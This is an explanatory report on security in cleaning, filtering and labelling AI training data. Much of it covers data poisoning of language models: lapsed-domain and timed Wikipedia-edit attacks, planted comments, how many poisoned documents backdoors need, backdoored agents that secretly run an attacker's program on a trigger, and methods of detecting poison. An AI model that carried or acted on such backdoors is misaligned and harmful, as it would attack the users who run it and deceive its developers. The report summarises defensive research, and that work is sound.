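# Security risks and standards in cleaning, filtering and labelling AI training data

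## How training data is prepared and where security comes in

Training data is the data that a machine-learning model learns from. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, learn in two main stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns general knowledge from very large amounts of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller, chosen data to give it particular skills or behaviour. Raw data is rarely fit for either stage, so developers first clean it by correcting, deduplicating, de-identifying or removing items. Much of the fine-tuning data also needs labels, which are answers, categories, ratings or preferences that people or other models add.

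Security matters in data preparation because a model gets its decision rules from data, and whoever controls the data also controls those rules. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partner agencies, gives this reason.

The training data for a large AI model is too extensive for anyone to read in full. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, reports more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and more than a billion images. The material comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from other public datasets, licensed collections, private third-party datasets, Anthropic's own crawler, users who allow it, other AI models and physical texts. The summary covers the removal of illegal content in a single sentence,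 which mentions filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking. Open projects publish far more detail. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, gives an unusually full account.

### One web page

Suppose a bicycle shop puts a repair guide on its website. The owner controls the text and can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers, the programs that download pages in bulk, to stay away. Anthropic says its crawler respects such requests "where appropriate". If the page is open, Common Crawl or a developer's crawler copies it as it stands at that moment. A developer can also buy data from a supplier, who decides what to include and may have altered the data. The buyer sees the delivered files and any records supplied with them.

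*Olmo 3* starts from 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. The crawler stores each page's code, including menus, advertisements and footers, so an extraction program has to pick out the main text. The choice of program affects how much text remains after filtering. In an experiment reported in *AICC* (2025), a model extracted the text for one corpus and a different extractor did so for another. After identical filtering, the first corpus had 372 billion tokens and the second had 317 billion.

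*Olmo 3* next applies rules that drop a page if its address is on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, if it is too short or too long, if it is full of symbols or repetition, if it contains common spam phrases, or if a small language classifier does not identify it as English. These rules remove 84.6% of the documents, leaving 38.8 billion. Developers write the rules, but outsiders can influence them. For example, the blocklist in *CuraWeb* (2026), another English web corpus, combines public lists with the developers' own. Whoever maintains a public list can therefore remove a site from a model's training data without handling the data.

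Other sites have probably copied the shop's guide, and deduplication removes the copies. In *Olmo 3* this takes three rounds:

- A program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of every text and drops exact copies, which brings 38.7 billion documents down to 12.8 billion.
- MinHash, a method for estimating how far two texts overlap, finds near-copies. The program keeps the one with the latest crawl date, and 9.8 billion documents remain.
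- The program cuts passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across the collection, such as boilerplate, but leaves at least one copy of each.

A drawback of preferring the newest copy is that someone who later publishes a slightly altered version of the guide may supply the text the model learns.

The remaining documents go to classifiers, programs that have learned from examples how to sort documents. *Olmo 3* uses one classifier for topic and one for quality, and sorts each document into one of 480 bins. The developers trained the quality classifier with chat conversations and question-and-answer data as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones, so "quality" here means something like resemblance to a helpful answer. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses heavier tools, language models from the Qwen series fine-tuned to remove noisy lines and to score every document on factual accuracy, coherence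 and safety, among other things. By this stage, models make most of the decisions, and the people in charge look at scores more often than at the documents themselves.

Personal data usually needs its own step. The pipeline of *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model, masks personal details in web text and keeps the rest of the page. For academic PDFs, the *Olmo 3* developers instead remove whole documents, depending on whether that type of document is meant for public circulation. A conference paper can name its authors and their employers, but a bank statement with the same details is removed. Human annotators helped to work out the document types, so some people had to look at such documents. One model checks the first page of each PDF for sensitive details, a smaller one classifies the document from its first 5,000 characters, and rules combine the results. Neither model receives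 details that appear deep inside a long file. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

Mixing determines how often each item appears in training. *Olmo 3* trained many tiny models on different proportions of sources such as web text, code and papers, used the results to predict which proportions would work best, and drew the final 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of 9.3 trillion. The final mix holds 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty in the original crawl. Documents can be included several times or left out depending on their quality, so a harmful page that scores well for quality may be included more than once.

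The order of the steps varies. *CuraWeb* removes exact copies, which reduces 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies its blacklist, which leaves 39.1 billion. *MoganBert-TR* instead deduplicates last. In both cases the result is then stored, and anyone with write access can change it after all the filters have run. Under the NSA guidance, whoever acquires data should therefore protect it against insiders and intruders from the moment it arrives.

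### One labelled example

More people handle fine-tuning data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA built a set of 40,476 comparisons between pairs of answers. Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model to score answers as people would, then use its scores to fine-tune a chatbot.

Each item in NVIDIA's dataset begins with a question that someone typed to a chatbot, taken from a public collection. NVIDIA had two of 17 language models answer the question, and filtered out unsafe material and personal data with software and by hand. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed more than 6,400 annotators (the people who label the data) from 77 countries and regions. Three to five annotators independently read the conversation and both answers. Each gave a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to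 3 (the second is much better) and justified it in a sentence or two.

NVIDIA then kept the three scores that were closest together, averaged them and rounded the result. If five annotators give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the label is 2. The company discarded the item if those three scores differed by more than 2 points, or if any annotator had judged neither answer valid.

Contractors can shape labels in ways that are hard for a buyer to trace. Scores from Scale AI's annotators cluster around −2 and 2, while scores from Translated's annotators cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to judge more firmly, but they add that Translated's questions may have been easier.

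Some developers keep more of the work in-house. *Cheems* (2025), on preference data in Chinese, reports a team of 29 professional annotators, two of whom judge each item independently. Disputes they cannot settle go to the data delivery team, then to data operations, and finally to the algorithm developers. A language model can also replace the annotators, as GPT-4 did for the datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar. This removes the contractor but introduces the model's biases. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers.

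### Poisoning, error and harm that nobody planted

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. In the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the attacker controls only a subset of the data and either adds or modifies items.

An attacker may simply want to make a model worse. Someone who scrambles enough of a spam filter's training labels can make the filter so unreliable that users give up on it. NIST classifies this as an attack on availability, since people can no longer rely on the system.

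An attacker may want a model to make only chosen errors and otherwise work well. Targeted poisoning causes errors on a few particular inputs, such as making a spam filter let through one specific message. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. For example, if the poisoned items all pair an odd phrase with the label "not spam", the finished filter passes any message that contains the phrase and works normally on everything else. The attacker needs access to the training data to plant the behaviour and to a later input to set it off, and NIST notes that no other attack in the literature needs both. Ordinary testing is a weak defence because the testers would have to happen to include the trigger in their test inputs.

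Much bad data does not come from attackers. The bicycle shop's guide may give the wrong torque for a bolt because the owner misremembered it, or a tired annotator may click the wrong score. The web also holds plenty of abuse, pornography and private details that people posted for reasons unrelated to AI models. The NSA guidance notes that third-party data can be wrong by accident or by malice. It recommends anomaly detection for malicious items, cross-checking and fact-checking for inaccurate information, and fuzzy matching for duplicates.

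A single filter rarely catches every problem in training data, because the problems differ in how they can be detected. A keyword list finds openly harmful pages but can miss a poisoned item that looks like an ordinary sentence. Anomaly detection looks for statistical outliers, so it misses abuse, which is common on the web, and errors such as a wrong torque figure, which reads just like a right one. Comparing several annotators' scores catches a mistake made by one of them but not a mistake they all make.

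### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Integrity, one of three properties security engineers use to describe what they protect, means that nobody has changed the data without authority. For example, a preference score of −2 in the database is still −2 when training begins. A hash can show that a shop's guide is the same file the crawler fetched, but not that the guide was accurate at the time.

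Confidentiality means that only people with a right to the data can see it. Including a bank statement in the training PDFs breaches confidentiality, and the breach is more serious if the model later repeats the account number to a stranger. NIST classifies such leaks under "privacy", the term that researchers who study attacks on machine learning have tended to prefer.

Availability means that users can access the data when they need it. If an intruder wipes the only copy of a labelled dataset, the annotators' work is lost. NIST uses the term slightly differently in its account of poisoning, where the model fails but the dataset may still be intact.

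### Law, standards and guidance

Official documents on preparing training data carry very different weight, and a law binds everyone it covers. For example, California's AB 2013 required developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data by 1 January 2026, including whether they had cleaned it and for what purpose, according to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO).

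Standards are technical requirements. Article 2 of China's Standardization Law (*中华人民共和国标准化法*, National People's Congress, 2017) requires compliance with mandatory national standards but only encourages the use of recommended ones. Mandatory standards carry the code GB and recommended ones GB/T. According to China Justice Observer, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails to meet a mandatory standard.

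A recommended standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract relies on it, but that exception can be broad. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that before developers can legally launch any model, they must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China and it must pass the administration's standards.

Official guidance has the least formal force. NIST states in a footnote that its guidance is voluntary and has no force of law. The NSA paper is also advisory.

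### One word for safety and security

The word 安全 (ānquán) in the Chinese documents poses a further problem for English readers. It covers both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm), so translators have to choose, according to a note in *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a translation from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Chinese drafters of a standard for generative AI services used "security" in their English title, while CSET's translation of the draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), mostly uses "safety".

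That draft, which a final version has since replaced, covers incitement to subvert state power, consent for the use of personal data, backdoor attacks and data backups. English speakers would divide these topics among content moderation, privacy law and cybersecurity, but the Chinese term 安全 covers them all, so a single standard can easily address them together.

The draft lists political content first among its risks. China Media Project attributes this to the Communist Party's aims, arguing that the standards do protect users but give priority to the regime's political security. Its article disagrees with researchers such as Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who sees a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on safeguards against catastrophic AI risks. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a Chinese developer can worry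 about catastrophic misuse as much as anyone abroad and still have to filter criticism of the Party out of its training data.

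## How poisoned data gets in and how little is needed

An outsider usually cannot change a developer's training data directly, but can change the public material it is collected from. The altered material must be there when someone downloads it, it must get through the filters, and there must be enough of it to affect the model.

### Lapsed domains and timed edits

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, holds the addresses and captions of about 400 million pictures, which each user downloads separately, perhaps years after the dataset's makers looked at them. In the meantime, some owners stop paying for their domain names, and whoever buys a lapsed domain controls what its addresses deliver. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that, for 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have bought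 enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar list. COYO-700M took almost a year to compile, and by the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for 1,000 dollars.

The researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged requests for the images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack was meant to make the model misclassify a chosen image, and it succeeded 60% of the time.

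Dataset makers can block this by publishing a hash of every image, so that a downloader can reject any file that has changed. Six of the datasets now do so, but the check also rejects many harmless images, because websites routinely resize and re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their hashes.

Attackers can poison Wikipedia data in a different way, by editing an article just before it is copied. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live pages and instead offers complete copies, which it starts making on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so in most cases Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made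 at a random moment seldom reaches a training set. But an edit made just before the article is copied stays in that copy for good, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page an hour later.

The researchers used 18 months of edit history to estimate that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below these percentages.

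The effect on a language model depends on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) puts Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data behind the first OLMo models, so an attacker could have poisoned about 0.27% of that data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents in the newer collection behind *Olmo 3*. The same attack would now reach roughly 0.004% of documents. The two papers may not be measuring quite the same thing, but the drop is large enough that Wikipedia no longer looks like the obvious target.

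### Comments, false pages and uploads

Attackers can also publish false text in bulk, which requires neither a lapsed domain nor good timing. They can fill their own websites with false pages, which may also mislead chatbots that search the web, or post comments on other people's sites. Graf and colleagues estimated how many such comments would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted ones, averaging 37.5 words, in their own copies of those pages and ran the copies through the text extractor and filters used for *Olmo 3*.

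The extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The rule-based filters then passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters passed 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, which is about 0.13%, or roughly one in 750.

Pages with their original comments passed the filters at about the same rate, 7.2%, which suggests that the comments had little effect on which pages the filters kept. Deduplicating whole documents also made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page. Attackers could not use advertisements to poison the data, because the text the crawler extracts never includes them.

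The real success rate could be lower than 0.13%. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites for ethical reasons, and many sites have spam protections that are not visible in a page's code.

An attacker can avoid most of this work by uploading a dataset to an open site. Anyone can publish one on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and the uploader controls every item in it. Developers train on such datasets. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses two datasets from Hugging Face in its fine-tuning mix. Problems also spread from one dataset to another. Carlini and colleagues note that LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of pictures from a larger LAION list, so anyone who controls addresses on the larger list probably controls some on the smaller one too.

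### How many documents it takes

Researchers long measured the strength of a poisoning attack by the percentage of training data that is poisoned. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether that is the right measure.

The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Half of the models received about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for using computing power well. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase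 and then random tokens, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken output. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked on the largest models even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

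Adding clean text may do little to counter the poison because the trigger never appears in it, so the model gets no evidence against the false pattern. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution of the poisoned data.

The researchers found the same thing with a different behaviour when they taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

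Fine-tuning follows a similar pattern. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) covers a more complicated behaviour, in which an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) makes hidden tool calls. Its 161 fine-tuning runs varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even where those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether dataset size matters than the GPT-3.5 experiment, where the size varied a hundredfold. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs seems to depend little on the size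 of the dataset and, given the gap between the two experiments, a great deal on the behaviour.

### A fixed number or a fixed percentage

The choice of measure reverses the forecast for larger models. The table assumes documents of 1,680 tokens, the average in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

| Training data | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.001% | Documents needed for 0.1% |
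|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 71 | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | 1,500 | 155,000 |
| 5.9 trillion tokens (*Olmo 3*) | 0.000007% | 35,000 | 3.5 million |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical larger dataset) | 0.000004% | 60,000 | 6 million |

If an attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data, an attacker has to write more than 800 times as many documents for the last row as for the first, which protects big models. If it needs a fixed number of documents, the attacker writes no more for the last row than for the first, and planting them gets easier because a developer who collects more pages gives outsiders more places to do it. The last two rows are extrapolations, since Souly and colleagues trained on at most 260 billion tokens.

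It is often unclear from older results whether a poisoning attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data or a fixed amount. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor for making models output gibberish worked when 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, but all their models trained on 100 billion tokens, so that percentage was always one million tokens.

Planted misinformation may behave differently from backdoors. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training collection, by replacing some of its text with medical misinformation. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre behind the work, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The attack needs no trigger, so a patient's ordinary question can bring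 out the error.

In this case, clean data can counteract poisoned data. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed's research papers and abstracts, which an outsider cannot simply edit. A larger collection would normally contain more correct statements about the same drug, so an attacker might well need more false ones. The 0.001% figure is alarming, but it does not show that 250 articles could corrupt a frontier model's medical knowledge.

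For general damage to a model, the percentage is clearly the better guide. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. With ε as the poisoned share and P as perplexity on clean text, they found approximately

Δ = P(poisoned) / P(clean) − 1 ≈ C·ε^a

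where C and a vary with the model's size and the length of training. If a model responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, a would be 2, and cutting the share tenfold would cut the damage a hundredfold. The measured exponents are not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that this comes from rare but informative examples, since a model that learns readily from those also learns readily from poison. They prove the effect for a simplified statistical model and offer the link to real language models only as a hypothesis. But whatever the exact exponent, a few hundred documents among trillions of tokens would do no noticeable general damage. Someone who wants to ruin a model outright needs a real share of its data, and here the growth of datasets does help the defender.

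### Whether the poison survives later training

Fine-tuning on clean data could remove behaviours that an attacker planted in pre-training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four planted behaviours in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, then fine-tuned the models on example answers and on preferences between answers.

Three of the four planted behaviours survived safety training. After a trigger, some models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, and others repeated private instructions from earlier in the conversation. A third group favoured a chosen product or a false fact without a trigger. The fourth behaviour, obeying harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive, which makes sense because safety training gives a model direct practice in refusing such requests.

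Souly and colleagues also trained their language-switching models on German questions with English answers to remove the backdoor. The switching fell almost to zero in one model and below 30% in another. However, they knew what they were trying to remove, and a developer unaware of a backdoor would not think to write examples against it.

In the comment experiment, fine-tuning removed most of the effect. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning, the gap was 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias. If that trend continues at larger sizes, models with more than 1.3 billion parameters would keep less of it.

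The results of Hu and colleagues suggest the opposite. They used models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to build agents that run commands on a user's computer. The models learned from poisoned pre-training text to download and run an attacker's program whenever a trigger appeared. All later training was clean and included practice on real command-line tasks.

The most effective trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, which a user's own request could easily contain. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. On a single try, the largest agent ran it 50.9% of the time. On ordinary test prompts without the trigger, none of the finished agents ran the command, and their scores matched clean models' scores.

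The results depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant carried out the command. Others stated the link between trigger and command as fact in plain technical prose, such as a note about a software change. Under the same conditions, the imitation conversations reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues think the prose gives a model a belief that survives fine-tuning because nothing in the clean data contradicts it.

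But 0.1% of the study's 100 billion tokens is about half a million short documents. With 250 documents, the backdoor failed at all three model sizes. With 2,500, the largest agent ran the command for 1.4% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string of characters. With 50,000 and the same kind of trigger, the small, middle and large models ran it for 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts. Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs elsewhere in the study differed widely (the middle-sized agent's 51.9% is an average of runs between 24.4% and 83.5%). The low-dose results therefore neither confirm nor refute that a constant number of documents is enough for this behaviour. They show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor, and that a backdoor that must survive agent training needs far more poisoned documents than one that only produces gibberish.

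### Getting past real filters

Souly, Zhang, Hu and their colleagues all put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, but a real attacker has to get them through collection and filtering first. Graf and colleagues combine the two problems and calculate that, with a success rate of 0.13% per page, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset must try about 190,000 pages. An attacker could reach that many pages with automated commenting.

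The calculation makes the attack look easier than it is, because it counts a 37-word comment as equal to one of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, which average 1,680 tokens and consist largely of random characters and word fragments. Filters that look for unnatural language can easily catch such text. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the gibberish attacks, but about two thirds of the planted false claims remained. The planted behaviour that needs the fewest documents is therefore also among the easiest to filter out. Plain prose like that of Hu and colleagues would probably get through more often, but they did not test it against a filter.

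It is also unclear whether these results hold for larger models. The largest model in any of these pre-training experiments has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Anthropic found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow, but limits this finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used lapsed domains to poison a dataset. They searched two image collections for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. Their search ended in 2022 and did not cover text.

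## Finding and removing poisoned data

A developer can search the data for poisoned items before training, or train a model first and use it to examine the data. Either way, most detectors score every item and discard those above a threshold. Detectors differ in what the score measures, and an attacker who knows the measure can try to keep poisoned items below the threshold.

### Distance from the average

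The simplest detectors look for outliers. They need a labelled dataset in which each item is a list of numbers, such as the word counts of an email. A program averages the items in each class to find the class's centre, μ_y, and scores each item x with label y by its straight-line distance from that centre:

s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖

The developer then discards, say, the most distant 5% of each class. This assumes that poisoned items resembling clean data would do little harm, so an attacker has to use unusual ones.

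In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this detector and four similar ones. One measures distance only along the line between two class centres, and another measures the distance to an item's fifth-nearest neighbour. The other two measure how badly a model trained on all the data fits the item, and how far the item departs from the main patterns of variation in the dataset. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these detectors, so they designed three that did. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

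The new attacks coordinate the poisoned items. If the attacker puts several in the same place, each has close neighbours even when it is far from all the clean data. Adding 3% more items hardly moves a class centre, so the attacker can predict the threshold and choose the most harmful items inside it. Koh and colleagues gave their attacker a lot of help, including the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, and their targets were simple linear classifiers. Still, their work made it hard to trust a detector tested only against attackers who ignored it.

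Later defences are designed either to detect poisoned data by examining how a trained model represents the data, or to limit what the poison can do without detecting it.

### Patterns inside a trained model

A neural network turns each input into a series of long lists of numbers, called activations. The lists from its last few layers serve as a summary, or representation, of the input. For example, a photo of a plane might have one altered pixel and the false label "bird". The rest of the photo is ordinary, but a model with a backdoor relies on the altered pixel, so that pixel has a large effect on the representation.

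Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this effect. They train a model on the suspect data and then go through the classes one at a time:

1. Compute the representation R(x) of every item in the class and subtract the class average, R̄.
2. Find the top singular vector, v, which is the direction in which these centred representations vary most.
3. Score each item by how far it lies along that direction: τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
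4. Discard the highest scorers, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned items the developer expects, and train a new model on the rest.

The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos with 5,000 in each of ten classes. In one test, 250 poisoned images made the model label 98.6% of pictures with the trigger as cats. The method removed all 250, and the retrained model labelled 8.3% of such pictures as cats, compared with 8.0% for a model trained only on clean images. In another test, the method missed 57 of the 250, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The method also removes many clean images. Because the developer does not know which class the attacker chose, the algorithm removes 375 images from each of the ten, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 are clean.

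Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups reliably if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the μs are the groups' average representations, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. At a share of 5%, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. At one in a million, they have to be about 2,400σ apart. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but it suggests that the method gets much weaker as poison gets rarer.

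The detector can also fail when many images are poisoned. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers specified which class the detector should examine and let it flag about 135 images. For most of the pairs of classes they tried, it found none of the poisoned images, because their representations were nearly the same as those of clean images.

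Activation clustering, introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), starts from the same material. It takes the activations of a model's last hidden layer, reduces them to ten numbers per item and uses k-means, a standard grouping algorithm, to split each class in two. K-means returns two groups even when the class is clean, so the developer still has to check whether one of them is poisoned. The best test was to train another model without the suspect group and have it classify that group. If the new model gives most of the items the same label, and it differs from the one they carry in the dataset, such as "stop sign" for items labelled as speed limit signs, they are probably poisoned. A test that needs less computation compares the sizes of the two groups, since clean classes tended to split more evenly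 than poisoned ones, at worst 70 to 30.

With 10% of each class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on film reviews in which 10% of the negative class was poison. However, Chen and colleagues did not test any class with less than 10% poison, and the size comparison needs a poisoned group large enough to form its own cluster. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), subtle triggers such as a single pixel may not separate well either. Another test that takes little compute measures how distinct the two groups are, but in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many clean sets of images scored higher on it than sets with backdoors.

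Spectral signatures and activation clustering both work class by class, which suits a classifier with a few labels. Pre-training text has no classes.

### Tracing bad behaviour back to its data

Influence estimates start from something bad that a model has already done. They estimate how much less likely that output would be if a given item had been absent from training. Removing each item in turn and retraining would give the answer directly, at an impossible cost, so influence functions approximate it:

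influence ≈ g_outputᵀ H⁻¹ g_item

Here g_item is the gradient for the training item, the direction in which the item pushes the model's parameters. The gradient for the bad output is g_output, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change. The result is a ranking of the training items. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) warns that such estimates can become fragile in deep models.

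Much of the recent evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on bad data from one narrow area, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. In *Concept Influence* (2026), removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour in every setting tested, and training on only the top 10–20% could produce a worse model than training on the whole mixed dataset. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the most influential examples differ between models, and that no convincing explanation was found for what makes an example influential.

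The scores are also hard to check. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), researchers scored 13,698 training examples, deleted groups of 685 and retrained to see how much less likely 71 bad answers became. The best method's scores had a high rank correlation (0.87) with the measured changes, but this result comes from the same ten groups that the researchers used to choose the method, and 67 of the 71 answers were to a single question. Scoring the data with every method took 11.7 hours on one high-end chip, while a language model's ratings of the same data cost a few dollars.

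*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions did well on backdoors when the data contained one trigger and much worse when it contained several. Simply looking for items with similar representations worked better. Both approaches need an example of the bad behaviour, so a developer can use them only after finding the backdoor.

### Language models as readers

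Given an item's text and a set of instructions, a language model can return a rating or a verdict on whether the item looks harmful. It can use the meaning of the text to flag items that an outlier detector misses.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini. In the basic version, the judge had no information about the attack. It read 1,000 items, listed suspicious themes and removed every item that matched them. In a dataset poisoned with a conspicuous trigger word, it caught every poisoned item and wrongly flagged 6.0% of the others, though the ones it flagged were objectionable for different reasons. On a clean dataset it flagged 7.8%.

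In another version, the researchers told the judge what the attack was. The judge then caught every item in a set about Israeli dishes, with no false positives. The set came from earlier work on innocent-looking data with harmful side effects, and a filter that looks for unusual word frequencies caught none of it. A real developer would seldom have such a precise description, and without one, the 6–8% of items wrongly flagged becomes a serious problem in a large dataset.

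### When poison is rare

Suppose a dataset holds a billion documents and 250 of them are poisoned, the number that was enough to create a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and that a detector catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. This detector is far better than the basic judge above.

| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents | about 247 | 2 or 3 |
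| 999,999,750 clean documents | about 1,000,000 | about 999,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged document is poisoned is 247.5 / (247.5 + 1,000,000), or about one in 4,000.

Whether this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Deleting them all removes 0.1% of the data and leaves two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create the gibberish backdoor. An attacker would have to plant 25,000 documents for 250 to survive. Losing so little data is worthwhile for a developer who only wants a safe model, unless the million clean documents deleted come mostly from one dialect or subject. A false-positive rate of 6% would remove 60 million clean documents.

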